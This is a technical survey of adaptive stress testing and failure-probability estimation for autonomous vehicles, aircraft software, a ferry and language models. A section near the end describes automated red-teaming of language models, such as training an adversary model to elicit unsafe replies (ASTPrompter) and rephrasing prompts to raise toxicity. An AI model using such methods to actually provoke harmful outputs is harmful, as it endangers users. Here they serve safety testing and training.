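Tree search had a better average than either kind of single-start network, the opposite of the 2018 result. However, its average covers only the 21 starts it solved, which may have been the easier ones.

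The general network's perfect count in the last row came from choosing among several starts in each region, which the other solvers couldn't do. From the same 32 starts, it found collisions that were more likely on average, but fewer of them. It found no collision from seven starts, although at least five of those could lead to one, because the single-start recurrent networks found collisions from 30 of the 32. The general network's failure to find a collision from a start therefore doesn't show that the start is safe.

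The general network's main benefit is that it requires less computation. Dividing each quantity into three parts instead of two would require 243 separate searches, while the general network has to be trained only once. It stopped improving after about 100 training iterations, while the sequence of separate networks was still improving after 500.

### Searching without a distance to guide it

All these solvers received a smaller penalty when the pedestrian ended up closer to the car. Without this distance-based penalty, the reward for likely disturbances may lead the adversary to ordinary, safe behaviour.

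Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, tried Go-Explore, an algorithm that had set records on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare. The algorithm keeps a pool of situations from earlier runs. It picks one, replays the disturbances that led there, and continues with random disturbances. It is more likely to pick situations with high estimated values and few visits. To avoid using the simulator's internal state, it labels each situation by its step number and a rounded version of its latest disturbance. Two quite different situations can therefore share a label, and the pool then keeps only one of them.

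| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian's starting distance | 4 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| Length of run | 50 steps of 0.1 s | 50 steps of 0.1 s | 100 steps of 0.05 s |
| Distance in the reward | Yes | No | No |
| Deep reinforcement learning | Likeliest collision | No collision | No collision |
| MCTS | Collision | Likeliest collision | No collision |
| Go-Explore | Collision, worst of the three solvers | Collision | Collision |

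The neural network did best with distance guidance and found nothing without it. The pedestrian also starts farther away in the medium scenario, so the experiment can't show how much of the change came from removing that guidance. The medium and hard scenarios are a cleaner comparison because both last five seconds and start from the same place, but the hard one requires twice as many choices. Random accelerations also tend to cancel out more over shorter steps, which makes it harder for random exploration to push the pedestrian off course.

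In the easy scenario, the average disturbance leads to a collision, so the best possible score is 0. None of the three solvers came near that score. Koren and Kochenderfer then applied the backward algorithm, which begins with one run that ends in failure. It starts the simulator a few steps before the end of that run and trains a network to cause the failure from there, which is relatively easy because only a few choices remain. It then moves the starting point back and trains again, until it reaches the beginning of the run. The network's choices are partly random, so it can depart from the original run and find a likelier failure.

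After this second phase, the collisions first found by MCTS and deep reinforcement learning both scored very close to 0. Go-Explore's collision improved too but remained worse than the one deep reinforcement learning had found on its own. The second phase used batches ten times as large as the first for the same number of iterations, so the extra simulation may explain some of the improvement.

### From a cheap simulator to an accurate one

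The backward algorithm can also start from a failure found in a different simulator. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Ahmed Nassar and Kochenderfer first found a collision at the crossing in a simulator that takes little compute, then used the algorithm to adapt it to a more accurate simulator. If the collision has no counterpart in the more accurate simulator, this often becomes clear near the end of the run, where tests are short. The algorithm stops after moving the starting point back five times in a row without finding a failure.

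The team tested four differences between simulators. The version that needed less computation used longer time steps, rounded every quantity to one decimal place, left out the filter that smooths the car's measurements, or replaced a simulated laser scanner with simple noise. The table shows how many steps each search took to find a failure.

| What the cheap simulator simplified | Cheap steps | Accurate steps, new network | Accurate steps, network from the cheap search | Accurate steps, direct search |
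| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time steps | 25,600 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 44,800 |
| Rounding | 57,200 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 46,800 |
| Measurement filter | 112,000 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 44,800 |
| Laser scanner | 100,000 | 6,330 | Not possible | 135,000 |

The algorithm cut the number of accurate steps by 56% to 95%, but these figures leave out the less accurate steps it also ran. In the filter case, the two-stage search took 114,750 steps of both kinds, even when it reused the network from the less accurate search, compared with 44,800 for a direct search. It saves computing time only if a less accurate step takes less than about three-eighths as long as an accurate one.

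Detailed industrial simulators easily meet that condition. In a final trial with NVIDIA's DriveSim, the algorithm found a collision in 4,060 accurate steps after 265,450 faster, less accurate ones. The accurate steps took ten hours, or about nine seconds each. At that speed, the 44,800 steps of a direct search would take more than four days. The team didn't run a direct search in DriveSim, so how much time the algorithm actually saved is unknown.

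Reusing the low-fidelity simulator's network was faster in the three cases that allowed it, but in other attempts it sometimes found no failure when a new network did. The team suggests that the old network had become too consistent in its choices to explore. Starting from a failure found in the low-fidelity simulator also steers the search away from failures that exist only in the accurate one. The team accepts this bias because they want one likely, instructive failure rather than an estimate of the overall risk.

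### Repeated runs and a fair baseline

The crossing experiments all test variants of one simple driving formula, and none of the papers reports how much the results vary when the same search is repeated. This variation can be large. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024), Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues trained a deep reinforcement learning adversary five times against an F-16 autopilot that prevents crashes into the ground. On average, 41% of the adversary's runs ended in failure, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points. That is about what would result if two of the five adversaries almost always succeeded and the other three never did.

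In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) checked an earlier report by Haq and colleagues that reinforcement learning beat random testing. They tested TransFuser, a neural network that drives a car in the CARLA simulator, and repeated each search 20 times. They searched for violations of six requirements, such as keeping to the lane, without considering how likely the violations were, so this was falsification.

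The learning method's original advantage over random testing came from a software setting that made random testing miss collisions the simulator's sensors had detected, while the learning method still received credit for them. On a straight road, random testing found an average of 1.70 violations in four hours with this setting and 6.20 without it. The learning method found 6.15. It stored its experience in a table with a separate row for every exact combination of 19 variables, most of them continuous, so it rarely encountered the same situation twice and had little chance to learn.

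Giamattei and colleagues then replaced the table with a neural network and searched only for collisions with the vehicle in front, which the adversary controlled. The network caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on two of the three routes but fewer on the third, a left turn. On that route, the network learned to steer the vehicle back towards the car under test, which increased its distance reward but rarely caused a collision.

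### A commercial truck planner

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy et al., 2026) compares search methods on planning software for a self-driving truck. Another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway, and the adversary adds errors to the truck's perception of that vehicle's position. The standard deviation of the error along the road is 1 m plus 2% of the distance to the vehicle, which is a specified upper limit on sensor error rather than a measurement from a real sensor.

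The commercial planner is much harder to make fail than the IDM, the formula used in the crossing experiments. In random simulation, the standard IDM collided in 40.1% of runs, while the commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000 runs. The team compared deep reinforcement learning with a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators. The diffusion model learned to produce a varied set of failures. Each method had 1,000 training runs and then 300 test runs.

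| Method | Test runs with a collision | Average log-likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deep reinforcement learning | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion model | 3.1% | −1,491 |

The reinforcement learning adversary caused far more collisions than the diffusion model, but they were far less likely. The average log densities differ by 1,380, a factor of about 10⁵⁹⁹ in density, although the comparison is exact only for runs of equal length. The team's plot of individual collisions also shows that the diffusion model consistently found the most likely ones.

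The diffusion model's collisions set a lower bound on the likelihood of the most likely failure, and the reinforcement learning adversary's collisions had likelihoods well below that bound. Although its reward was designed to find the most likely failure, the adversary had mainly learned a reliable way to cause collisions.

Warner and colleagues found a sign of this in the adversary's disturbances. A collision requires errors that shift the perceived vehicle to the left, but the adversary first shifted it to the right, which served no purpose. They attribute the rightward shift to the adversary's objective of maximizing log-probability and reward. However, zero error has the highest density under their noise model, so the shift lowers the reward. Incomplete training seems a more likely explanation.

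The results also depended heavily on the training settings. With learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.0003, 96% of training runs ended in a collision, but with 0.00005 and 0.001 only 3% did. As with tree search, a smaller fixed penalty for a safe run led to fewer but more likely collisions. Reducing it from 10,000 to 1,000 lowered the collision rate from 96% to 72% and raised the average log-likelihood from −5,360 to −2,124.

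Diffusion models also did well in other recent work. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), up to 21.34% of a diffusion model's samples caused a collision. In all but one driving scenario, its samples produced failures more often than those from the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a simple distribution to the most dangerous runs. Warner and colleagues didn't test tree search, so their results don't show how MCTS would perform against the commercial planner.

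## Case studies in flight planning, ships and language models

In the aircraft and driving tests, the software under test made a decision at every step, and the adversary changed the conditions between decisions. Testers have also applied the method to a flight planner that receives its whole route at once, to a ferry with delayed sensors and to language models. These testers had to choose which inputs the adversary would control and what probability to assign to each input, and some left probability out of the reward.

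### A flight planner that needs the whole route

An airliner's flight management system guides the autopilot along a planned route. Its trajectory predictor takes two airports, a list of waypoints and the winds along the way, and computes a detailed path of straight lines and curves. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested a predictor from a commercial system still in development.

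The predictor gives a length for each turn, which should match the length a tester calculates from the turn's angle and radius. The team counted a difference of more than 10 feet as a failure.

The adversary chose seeds that determined 12 waypoints between San Francisco and Los Angeles and the wind at each one. All four inputs at each waypoint were normally distributed.

| Input at each waypoint | Mean | Spread | Source |
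| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direction from the previous waypoint | 180° | 45° | An expert |
| Distance from the previous waypoint | 50 nautical miles | 30 nautical miles | An expert |
| Wind direction | −88.5° | 39.5° | Weather observations |
| Wind speed | 66.8 knots | 24.4 knots | Weather observations |

The adversary's tree search collected all the waypoints, ran the predictor once and received the whole reward at the end. Running the predictor on the partial route after every waypoint would have taken up to 12 times as many runs of a slow program.

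Delaying the reward doesn't by itself change which choice is best, because the log-probabilities of the earlier steps add the same amount to every choice at a node. However, Moss and colleagues also changed the formula:

- 100 × (log p − d) if the run ends in a failure
- log p − d if it ends without one
- 0 for every earlier step

Here p is the probability density of the run's inputs, and the miss distance d is 100 × log(10 feet / largest error). The miss distance is zero when the largest error is 10 feet and negative when it is greater, so a worse failure earns a higher reward.

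Maximizing this reward no longer finds the most likely failure. Doubling the error lowers d by 69, which has the same effect on the reward as making the inputs about 10³⁰ times as likely. Like the textbook's general reward, the formula combines harm and probability, and here harm counts for far more.

Multiplying by 100 also lowers a failure's score when log p − d is negative. If the spreads in the table are standard deviations, as their units suggest, a typical run of 12 waypoints has a log-density of about −237. A failure with an error of 50 feet has d = −161, so it scores 100 × (−237 + 161), or about −7,600. A typical safe run scores about −644, so this failure ranks far below it, as do most failures with errors under about 100 feet. Adding a fixed bonus for failure would have avoided the problem.

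### What the flight planner tests found

The team compared the tree search with plain simulation and the cross-entropy method. They also ran the predictor on routes from a navigational database, as the developers usually did to look for failures. Each method had 5,000 runs.

| Method | Runs with a failure | First failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routes from the database | 0 | None |
| Plain simulation | 5 | Run 128 |
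| Cross-entropy method | 24 | Run 249 |
| Tree search | 4,394 | Run 61 |

The tree search was much better at producing failures than the cross-entropy method, even though the latter's initial distribution placed waypoints only 1 nautical mile apart on average, and short distances caused many of the failures. The 4,394 failures aren't thousands of separate defects, because after about 500 runs the search mostly exploited failures it had already found. Moss and colleagues note that some of the resulting cases may differ only slightly.

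The evidence that the tree search's failures were also more likely is weaker. The team reports a relative likelihood of 13.1 compared with plain simulation, and their formula divides one log-likelihood by another. Both logarithms should be negative, so a ratio above 1 would mean that the tree search's failures were less likely. The value for the cross-entropy method, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶¹, is also far too small to be a ratio of two such logarithms. The figures make more sense as ratios of densities. In that case, the tree search's advantage is only 2.6 points of log-likelihood, while the log-likelihoods of random runs have a standard deviation of about 4.9. The baseline also contains only five failures.

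Many of the failures involved two identical waypoints in a row. The tree search also found failures in which the waypoints were close together but not identical. In one example, they were 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn continued for about 3 nautical miles past its intended end. The team passed the failures on to the developers, giving them a specific defect to fix.

It is less clear how often such a route would occur in practice. Under the expert's distribution, a distance of zero has a quarter of the peak density, so placing one waypoint almost on top of another lowers the log-likelihood by only 1.4. None of the database routes came close to failing, and their largest error was about two inches. Moss and colleagues say that to judge the effect on a flight, each failure would have to be run through the complete flight management system with a model of the aircraft.

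Testers can use the same approach to look for other errors if they define a suitable failure and miss distance. Moss's (2021) master's thesis, *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, adds definitions for kinks, disconnected segments and errors in course direction.

### A ferry with delayed sensors

The adversary in the ferry tests interfered with the system's perception. In 2022, Hjelmeland and colleagues used adaptive stress testing to find simulated collisions between mA2, an autonomous ferry, and other vessels. Their detailed simulator was slow, which limited how much they could search. Lytskjold and Mengshoel (2023) tried to make the search faster in *Speeding up Adaptive Stress Testing*.

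In the main example, the adversary controls the delay in the ferry's information about another vessel. When the delay is long, the ferry uses the vessel's old position to calculate the areas it must avoid. A collision counts as a failure.

In the most likely collision found, the other vessel turns sharply, but a long delay hides the turn from the ferry. The delay then shortens, and the ferry stops for the vessel. Shortly before the collision, the delay grows again and puts the areas to avoid in the wrong place. The ferry speeds up and has too much momentum to stop when the danger becomes clear.

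This failure requires the delay to go from long to short and back to long during one encounter. How likely that is depends on how delays vary in the ferry's real sensors. If something like heavy computing load keeps delays long for a minute at a time, such rapid changes would be rare. Lytskjold and Mengshoel don't describe any measurements that support their delay probabilities.

Their printed objective also repeats the journal article's mistake of multiplying probabilities instead of summing their logarithms. A search that used the objective as printed would respond almost entirely to distances and collisions.

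To save time, their version of tree search regularly commits to the most visited choice and saves the simulator's state there, so that later runs don't have to start from the beginning. Unlike the early aircraft search, which committed to choices in a similar way, this algorithm builds many trees, so a later tree can begin with a different choice.

Saving states cut the average time per run on the detailed simulator from 0.94 to 0.52 seconds. This is about the expected reduction, because the starting point moves steadily from the first step to nearly the last, so runs simulate a little over half of the steps on average. The tester needs a simulator that can restore a saved state.

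Lytskjold and Mengshoel also added two neural networks, one to choose disturbances during rollouts and one to estimate how promising a choice is. They measured the effect in a toy simulator where the tested vessel sails straight ahead without trying to avoid anything, while the adversary steers the other vessel. They tested each version with 200 searches of 9,000 runs each.

| Search | Searches that found a collision |
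| --- | --- |
| New version with both networks | 39% |
| New version with the rollout network only | 37% |
| New version with the value network only | 20.5% |
| New version without networks | 29.5% |
| Earlier seed-based tree search | 35.5% |

The best version beat the earlier search by 3.5 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of about five. The value network on its own seems to have made the search worse. The team combined these collision rates with the time saved on the detailed simulator to claim that the complete method could double efficiency. They didn't measure that improvement in a test of the actual ferry software.

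### Treating text as a trajectory

A tester can precisely calculate the probability that a language model assigns to a run. The model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. The text so far is the state, adding a token is a transition, and the log-likelihood of a passage is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

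The adversary writes part of a conversation and the language model under test continues it. The run is a failure if a classifier judges the continuation unsafe. Applied directly, the original reward would give the adversary the log-likelihood of its text if the run fails and −∞ otherwise. Classifiers usually return a score between 0 and 1, so the tester would have to choose a cut-off for failure.

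A language model normally draws its reply at random, so the probability of a particular failure is the probability of the adversary's text multiplied by the probability of the unsafe reply given that text. An unusual message that nearly always leads to an unsafe reply may therefore produce a more likely failure than a very ordinary message that almost never does.

Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, applied adaptive stress testing to models that had been trained on large amounts of text but had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The adversary was another language model. It continued ordinary Reddit conversations for up to three turns, and the team had removed any conversations that were already unsafe. Its reward had three parts:

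- the classifier's score for the tested model's reply
- the classifier's score for the adversary's text and the reply together
- the average log-probability per token of the adversary's text, multiplied by a weight γ

The tested model supplies the probabilities in the third part. They measure how likely the model would be to write the adversary's text if it continued the conversation alone.

This method optimizes likelihood but doesn't look for the most likely failure. Safe replies carry no fixed penalty, so very ordinary text that draws a safe reply can score higher than unusual text that draws an unsafe one. The weight γ has the same role as λ in the textbook's general reward. The likelihood term also leaves out the probability of the reply, although frequent unsafe replies will raise the adversary's average score.

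Averaging over tokens also changes the ranking. Suppose one message has 5 tokens with an average log-probability of −3, and another has 20 tokens with an average of −2. The second has the higher average, but the totals are −15 and −40, so the first is about 70 billion times as probable. Using the total instead would push the adversary toward very short messages, because every extra token lowers it. The average is a reasonable measure of how natural a message looks, but it doesn't measure how often the whole message would occur.

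Hardy and colleagues trained the adversary by generating pairs of messages, ranking each pair by reward and making the better message more likely. The trained model can write many different messages. They wanted it partly to create examples for safety training, and a single most likely failure would have been much less useful for that.

The adversary drew unsafe replies from the tested model about five times as often as the best competing method. The team also says that the adversary's text was about twice as likely. These two comparisons seem to use different competitors, since the method with the second-highest success rate wrote slightly more predictable text than the adversary did. The main results come from a single training run. When the team varied γ, they got more unsafe replies by accepting less likely text.

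In a small follow-up test, researchers trained GPT-2, an older language model, to avoid the kind of text the adversary wrote. This roughly halved the average unsafety score of GPT-2's replies. The result suggests that such text could be useful in training, but GPT-2 had no earlier safety training, so the same examples may help a newer model less.

### Language models that choose actions

A language model can also act as the policy under test. In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) used language models to drive a car on a simulated highway. At each moment, the model reads a description of the traffic and chooses to change lanes, accelerate, slow down or carry on.

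The adversary takes a single moment and changes how it is described to the model. It can remove any of four kinds of sensor reading, add noise, shuffle the order of the details, remove worked examples, and ask for either cautious or aggressive driving. At least one kind of reading must remain, so there are 240 possible combinations. The team asks the model for five decisions under each combination tried.

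The adversary's reward is based on one of three measures of how bad the decisions are. Two measure how much the five decisions disagree, and the third measures how badly they perform in the driving simulator. After each change to the description, the adversary receives the increase in the chosen measure. These increases add up to the final value, so the adversary searches for the description that produces the worst decisions.

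This reward doesn't include probability. If losing the speed reading confuses the model as much as losing three kinds of reading at once, both score the same. The original method would score the first higher whenever a single sensor fault is more likely. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that a tester could penalize the loss of more reliable sensors, but don't do this in their experiments. Their study uses the tree search from adaptive stress testing and keeps the name, but it doesn't look for the most likely failure.

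The results still show large differences between models. Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) gave at least three different decisions under about 60% of the combinations, compared with about 24% for Qwen 3 (8 billion). In a separate test with changes chosen by hand, shuffling the details drastically affected decisions, even though the information stayed the same. This matters to anyone building such a planner, because software could easily list nearby vehicles in a different order from one moment to the next.

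The benefit of the tree search is doubtful. Shorter searches covered about a quarter of the combinations, and, averaged over the models, 43% to 47% of those they visited produced at least three different decisions. The share was 45% or 46% when the search covered almost every combination. If the search had learned where the confusing descriptions were, the shorter searches should have had a higher share. Checking all 240 combinations at one moment takes only 1,200 model calls, so a tester with a few important situations could try every combination in each.

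Other searches for language model failures also focus on how often or how badly the model fails. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a tree search that favours test questions with high failure rates and ones it has rarely explored. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025) ranks altered questions by the tested model's success rate and by their depth in the search tree. The EvoTox system in *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) repeatedly rephrases prompts to make the replies more toxic. Human raters judged its prompts natural. This is some evidence that people might write them, but it doesn't provide a probability for ranking one failure above another.

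### How well founded the probabilities are

The term "most likely" refers to the tester's model of the disturbances, and the evidence for these models varies widely.

| System | What the adversary controls | Basis for the probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Pilots' manoeuvres | A statistical model of US radar data |
| Flight planner | Winds | Weather observations |
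| Flight planner | Waypoints | An expert's judgement |
| Ferry | Sensor delay | No stated data |
| Language model producing text | The preceding text | The tested model's own predictions |
| Language model as driver | Sensor readings and wording | No probabilities in the reward |

The aircraft encounter model has the strongest basis because it describes how real aircraft move from one second to the next. The flight planner's winds also come from data, but the simulator draws the wind at each waypoint independently, while real winds 50 nautical miles apart tend to be similar. If the wind is two standard deviations stronger than average at all 12 waypoints, the simulator lowers the log-likelihood by 24. If one wind speed applied to the whole route, the reduction would be 2. A model can therefore have the right distribution at each point and still greatly underestimate the probability of a steady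 strong wind.

The waypoint model is rougher. Twelve legs of 50 nautical miles total 600, about twice the distance between the two airports. The normal distribution also gives about one leg in 20 a negative length. Moss and colleagues could have estimated the distances between waypoints from their database of real routes. That would probably have made near-duplicate waypoints much less likely, though it might also have made the search less likely to reach the defect they found.

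For the ferry, a log of real sensor delays would provide the distribution of delays and show how a delay changes over time. Without such a log, the search can show that a certain pattern of delays causes a collision, but its ranking of patterns by likelihood has little empirical support.

Language models learn their probabilities from far more data than any radar model, but those probabilities describe the text a model would produce, while a tester usually wants to know what people will write. For example, in tests by Hardy and colleagues, prompts that people had written to provoke unsafe replies had lower probabilities than the model's own text. Those prompts aren't typical of ordinary users either. To find the failures that users are most likely to meet, a tester could train a separate model on real user messages and use its probabilities in the reward.

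## What a most likely failure shows about risk

Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray recommend in *Policy Validation* that the tester replay the most likely failure found by a search and judge whether it merits concern. If the trajectory seems "extremely implausible", they write, we can feel more confident that the policy is safe. This inference is weaker than it looks because the risk is the combined probability of all failures, and each trajectory can be very improbable even when failure is common.

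### Bounds on the failure probability

Let P(F) be the overall probability of failure from a given starting state, and let M be the number of different runs that fail. In a model with discrete probabilities,

P(τ*) ≤ P(F) ≤ M × P(τ*)

The lower bound holds because τ* is one of the failures, and the upper bound holds because no failure is more probable than τ*. In the three-step separation example, τ* has probability 0.01 and three runs fail, so P(F) lies between 0.01 and 0.03. Its exact value is 0.0165.

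The lower bound is useful in any discrete model because the risk is at least the probability of any failure a search finds, even if that failure isn't the most likely one. The upper bound quickly becomes useless as runs get longer. With three possible outcomes per step, a 50-step run has 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, possible sequences, and the tester rarely knows how many of them fail. If τ* has probability 10⁻²⁰ and all of the sequences might fail, the upper bound is about 7,000, although no probability can exceed 1.

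A tighter upper bound is the total probability of all runs, safe or not, that are no more probable than τ*, since every failure is among them. In the separation example, these runs are the three failures and the safe run 2-1-1-1, and their probabilities sum to 0.021. A tester can estimate this total by simulating ordinary runs and finding the fraction whose log-likelihood is no higher than that of τ*.

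The same comparison shows why a tiny probability can be misleading. Suppose the most likely collision in the 40-second aircraft encounter has ten random pushes and 30 seconds without one. Its probability is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. But a push occurs in half of all seconds on average, so a typical run has about 20 pushes and is a thousand times less probable than this collision. More than 99.9% of all runs have at least ten pushes, so the tighter bound is almost 1 and gives no reassurance. If the most likely collision needed 30 pushes, the bound would be 0.0011, which would be evidence of safety.

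When disturbances are continuous, the likelihood of the most likely failure is not even a lower bound on the failure probability, because it is a density, whose value depends on the units. *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2025) describes a drone that has lost control of its altitude. Its altitude changes randomly each second, with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the run fails if the drone drops more than 15 m in five seconds. The most likely failure is a drop of 3 m every second. Its density is 1.7 × 10⁻¹² with distances in metres and 1.7 × 10⁻²⁷ in millimetres, while the failure probability is 9.9 × 10⁻¹² in both cases.

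*Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) warns that people can easily mistake such densities for evidence of exceptionally low risk. A tester can still use the densities to rank runs of equal length that are described with the same variables, so the paper goes too far when it calls them meaningless for comparing failures.

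### One failing path or two hundred

Suppose system A has a single failing path, with probability 0.01, and system B has 200 failing paths with probability 0.001 each.

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the most likely failure | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Overall failure probability | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Failure probability after fixing one path | 0 | 0.199 |

System B fails twenty times as often as system A, even though its most likely failure is a tenth as likely as system A's. Repairing each system's most likely failure eliminates all of system A's failures but barely changes how often system B fails.

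The textbook can be defended on the grounds that a person watching a replay judges the kind of event rather than the exact path. If the 200 paths in system B all show a pedestrian stepping into the road at slightly different moments, a reviewer who sees one of them will probably recognize a common situation. This defence fails if the paths are 200 unrelated mishaps, because each would look like a freak accident and its replay would not reveal the other 199. That is a realistic worry for a mature system, whose designers have usually already removed the common causes of failure.

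On a small problem, the tester doesn't need to infer the risk from τ* at all. The table of values that gives the most likely failure also gives the overall probability if the tester replaces the maximum with a weighted sum:

Pₖ(s) = the sum of T(s′ | s, π(s)) × Pₖ₋₁(s′) over all next states s′

Here Pₖ(s) is the probability of failing from state s within k steps. In the separation example, with two steps left, it is 0.0575 from level 1 and 0.01 from level 2. With three steps left at level 2, it is 0.2 × 0.0575 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.0165. Computing Pₖ takes about as much work as finding τ*, so a tester has to rely on single trajectories only when the table would be too large.

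### Errors in the search and in the model

The search may also miss the real τ* on large problems. In the tests of a commercial truck planner, reinforcement learning found collisions that were far less likely than those from a diffusion model. A tester with only the reinforcement learning results could have dismissed them as implausible and treated an incomplete search as evidence that the planner was safe.

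An error in the transition model can cause failures to be ranked in the wrong order of likelihood. Suppose one collision needs ten downward pushes in a row, each with probability 0.25, and another needs a single sensor fault with probability 10⁻⁵. If the pushes are independent, ten in a row have probability 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million, so the sensor fault is about ten times as likely. But if the pushes come from downdraughts, and each has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the probability of ten in a row rises to 0.25 × 0.8⁹, or about 0.034. That is more than 3,000 times the probability of the sensor fault. Pushes can still occur 25% of the time on average if each series starts less often, so a tester who checked only the average frequency would not notice the error.

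Some errors leave out a cause altogether, such as the sensor noise missing from the aircraft simulator. An omission can also make a failure seem too likely, as when the same simulator left out the effect of traffic alerts on pilots.

The textbook addresses this by testing the policy on altered models. It takes the collision avoidance policy designed for an acceleration limit of 1 m/s² and recomputes the collision probability for other limits. At 0.25 m/s², a level aircraft needs 20 seconds rather than five to reach a climb of 5 m/s, and the policy performs poorly from some states. At 1.25 m/s², the policy is slightly safer than under the original model.

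If the results hold under all plausible changes, the tester has more reason to trust them. But the tester still has to think of the relevant changes. Testing different acceleration limits, for example, wouldn't reveal that real pushes tend to come in series. The textbook recommends designing the policy with a simple model, so that the policy doesn't depend on doubtful details, and evaluating it with a model as complex as the tester can justify.

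The choice of model also affects which failures the search finds. Lipkis and Agogino point out that plain simulation can miss a whole type of failure if the model leaves out a small correlation between steps. An adversary is less sensitive to this omission because it can choose ten pushes in a row even when the model makes them very unlikely. The omission lowers the score of that failure but doesn't prevent the adversary from finding it.

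### Proving that no failure exists

Formal verification can prove that a model contains no failures, which no search can do. Lee and colleagues describe two main approaches: model checking, which examines every state and path, and theorem proving, which looks for a mathematical proof that a safety property always holds. If an automated theorem prover finds no proof, the property may still hold.

The main obstacle to formal verification is the size of the system. A system with ten variables that can each take 100 values has 10²⁰ states. Methods that avoid listing the states individually can handle some very large systems, but Corso and colleagues note that neural networks with millions of parameters are generally too large for formal verification. A proof for a simplified version of the system applies only to that version.

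Random environments also make it difficult to prove that a system cannot fail. If wind gusts follow a normal distribution, they can be any strength, so almost every system can fail. The tester can instead assume a maximum gust and prove safety within that limit, or use probabilistic model checking to prove that the failure probability is below a threshold. Both proofs depend on assumptions about the wind that may be wrong.

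Proof and search can therefore cover different parts of the same system. Engineers can verify the core logic in a simplified model and stress-test the complete program in a detailed simulator. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz, Corso and Moss, covers both approaches. According to Penguin Random House's description, it begins by formulating validation problems within a common framework, then covers sampling methods for falsification and for estimating failure probabilities. Later topics include formal methods for reachability analysis, which calculates the states a system can reach, as well as explainability and runtime monitoring.

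### Importance sampling

When a system is too large for an exact calculation and its failures are too rare for plain simulation, importance sampling can estimate P(F). The tester makes failures more common in the simulator and then corrects for this by giving each failing run a weight. The altered distribution of runs, P′, is called the proposal distribution. The estimate from n runs is

P(F) ≈ (1/n) × the sum of P(τ) / P′(τ) over the runs that failed

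If the simulator produces a certain failure 25 times as often as it would really occur, each occurrence counts for 1/25.

In the separation example, a tester could raise the probability of moving down a level to 0.5 at levels 1 and 2. Suppose the probability of staying is then 0.1 at level 1 and 0.3 at level 2.

| Failing run | True probability | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
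| 2-1-0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 2-2-1-0 | 0.005 | 0.075 | 0.067 |
| 2-1-1-0 | 0.0015 | 0.025 | 0.06 |

Now 35% of the runs fail instead of 1.65%, and the average weight, counting safe runs as zero, is still 0.0165. Reaching a relative standard error of 0.1 takes about 200 runs, compared with about 6,000 for plain simulation.

The ideal proposal produces only failures, each in proportion to its true probability:

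P*(τ) = P(τ) / P(F) if τ is a failure, and 0 otherwise

Every run then has a weight of exactly P(F), so one run gives an exact estimate. An exercise in *Policy Validation* shows this with a random number between 0 and 5 that scores −1 if it is at most 1 and 0 otherwise. The ideal proposal draws only from 0 to 1, where every draw has a weight of 0.2, so a single draw gives the exact average score of −0.2.

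The formula for P* contains P(F), the number the tester wants to find, so the tester has to approximate P*. For its 20-second aircraft encounter, the textbook used dynamic programming on a simplified grid to calculate the collision probability from each starting state, then started more runs from the dangerous ones. A tester who can't solve a simplified version of the problem needs another way to find the dangerous conditions.

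A poor proposal can be worse than plain simulation. If the altered simulator in the separation example never stayed at level 2, it could not produce the failure 2-2-1-0, and the estimate would converge to 0.0115 no matter how many runs the tester made. Corso and colleagues therefore require the proposal to give every possible failure some chance of occurring.

Giving a failure a small chance of occurring in the altered simulator may not be enough for an accurate estimate. Suppose the altered simulator stays at level 2 with probability 0.0001. The failure 2-2-1-0 then has a weight of 200. A set of 1,000 runs has a 97.5% chance of not including this failure, in which case the estimate will probably be close to 0.0115. If the failure occurs once, it adds 0.2 to the estimate. The standard error from a set without this failure doesn't reflect the possible error, because it depends only on the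 weights that the tester has seen.

### Using the adversary to choose the samples

The ideal proposal P* is the distribution over failures, which gives the probability of each run given that the system failed. In the separation example, 2-1-0 accounts for 61% of failures, 2-2-1-0 for 30% and 2-1-1-0 for 9%. The most likely failure is the peak of this distribution, so it is a natural starting point for building a proposal.

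Lipkis and Agogino used this connection in 2023. They first trained an adversary to cause likely failures. They then simulated new runs with disturbances drawn from the original distribution, shifted to centre on the adversary's choices. At each step, the disturbance had a 5% chance of coming from the unshifted distribution instead. They used the weights to correct for these changes.

The method was tested on a simulated aircraft that approaches a runway in gusty wind and fails if it lands too far to the left or right. The aircraft does nothing to correct its course, so its exact failure probability could be calculated.

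| | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Exact failure probability | 4.02 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Estimate | 3.25 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Standard error of the estimate | 1.38 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Runs to train the adversary | 25,000 |
| Weighted runs | 10 million |

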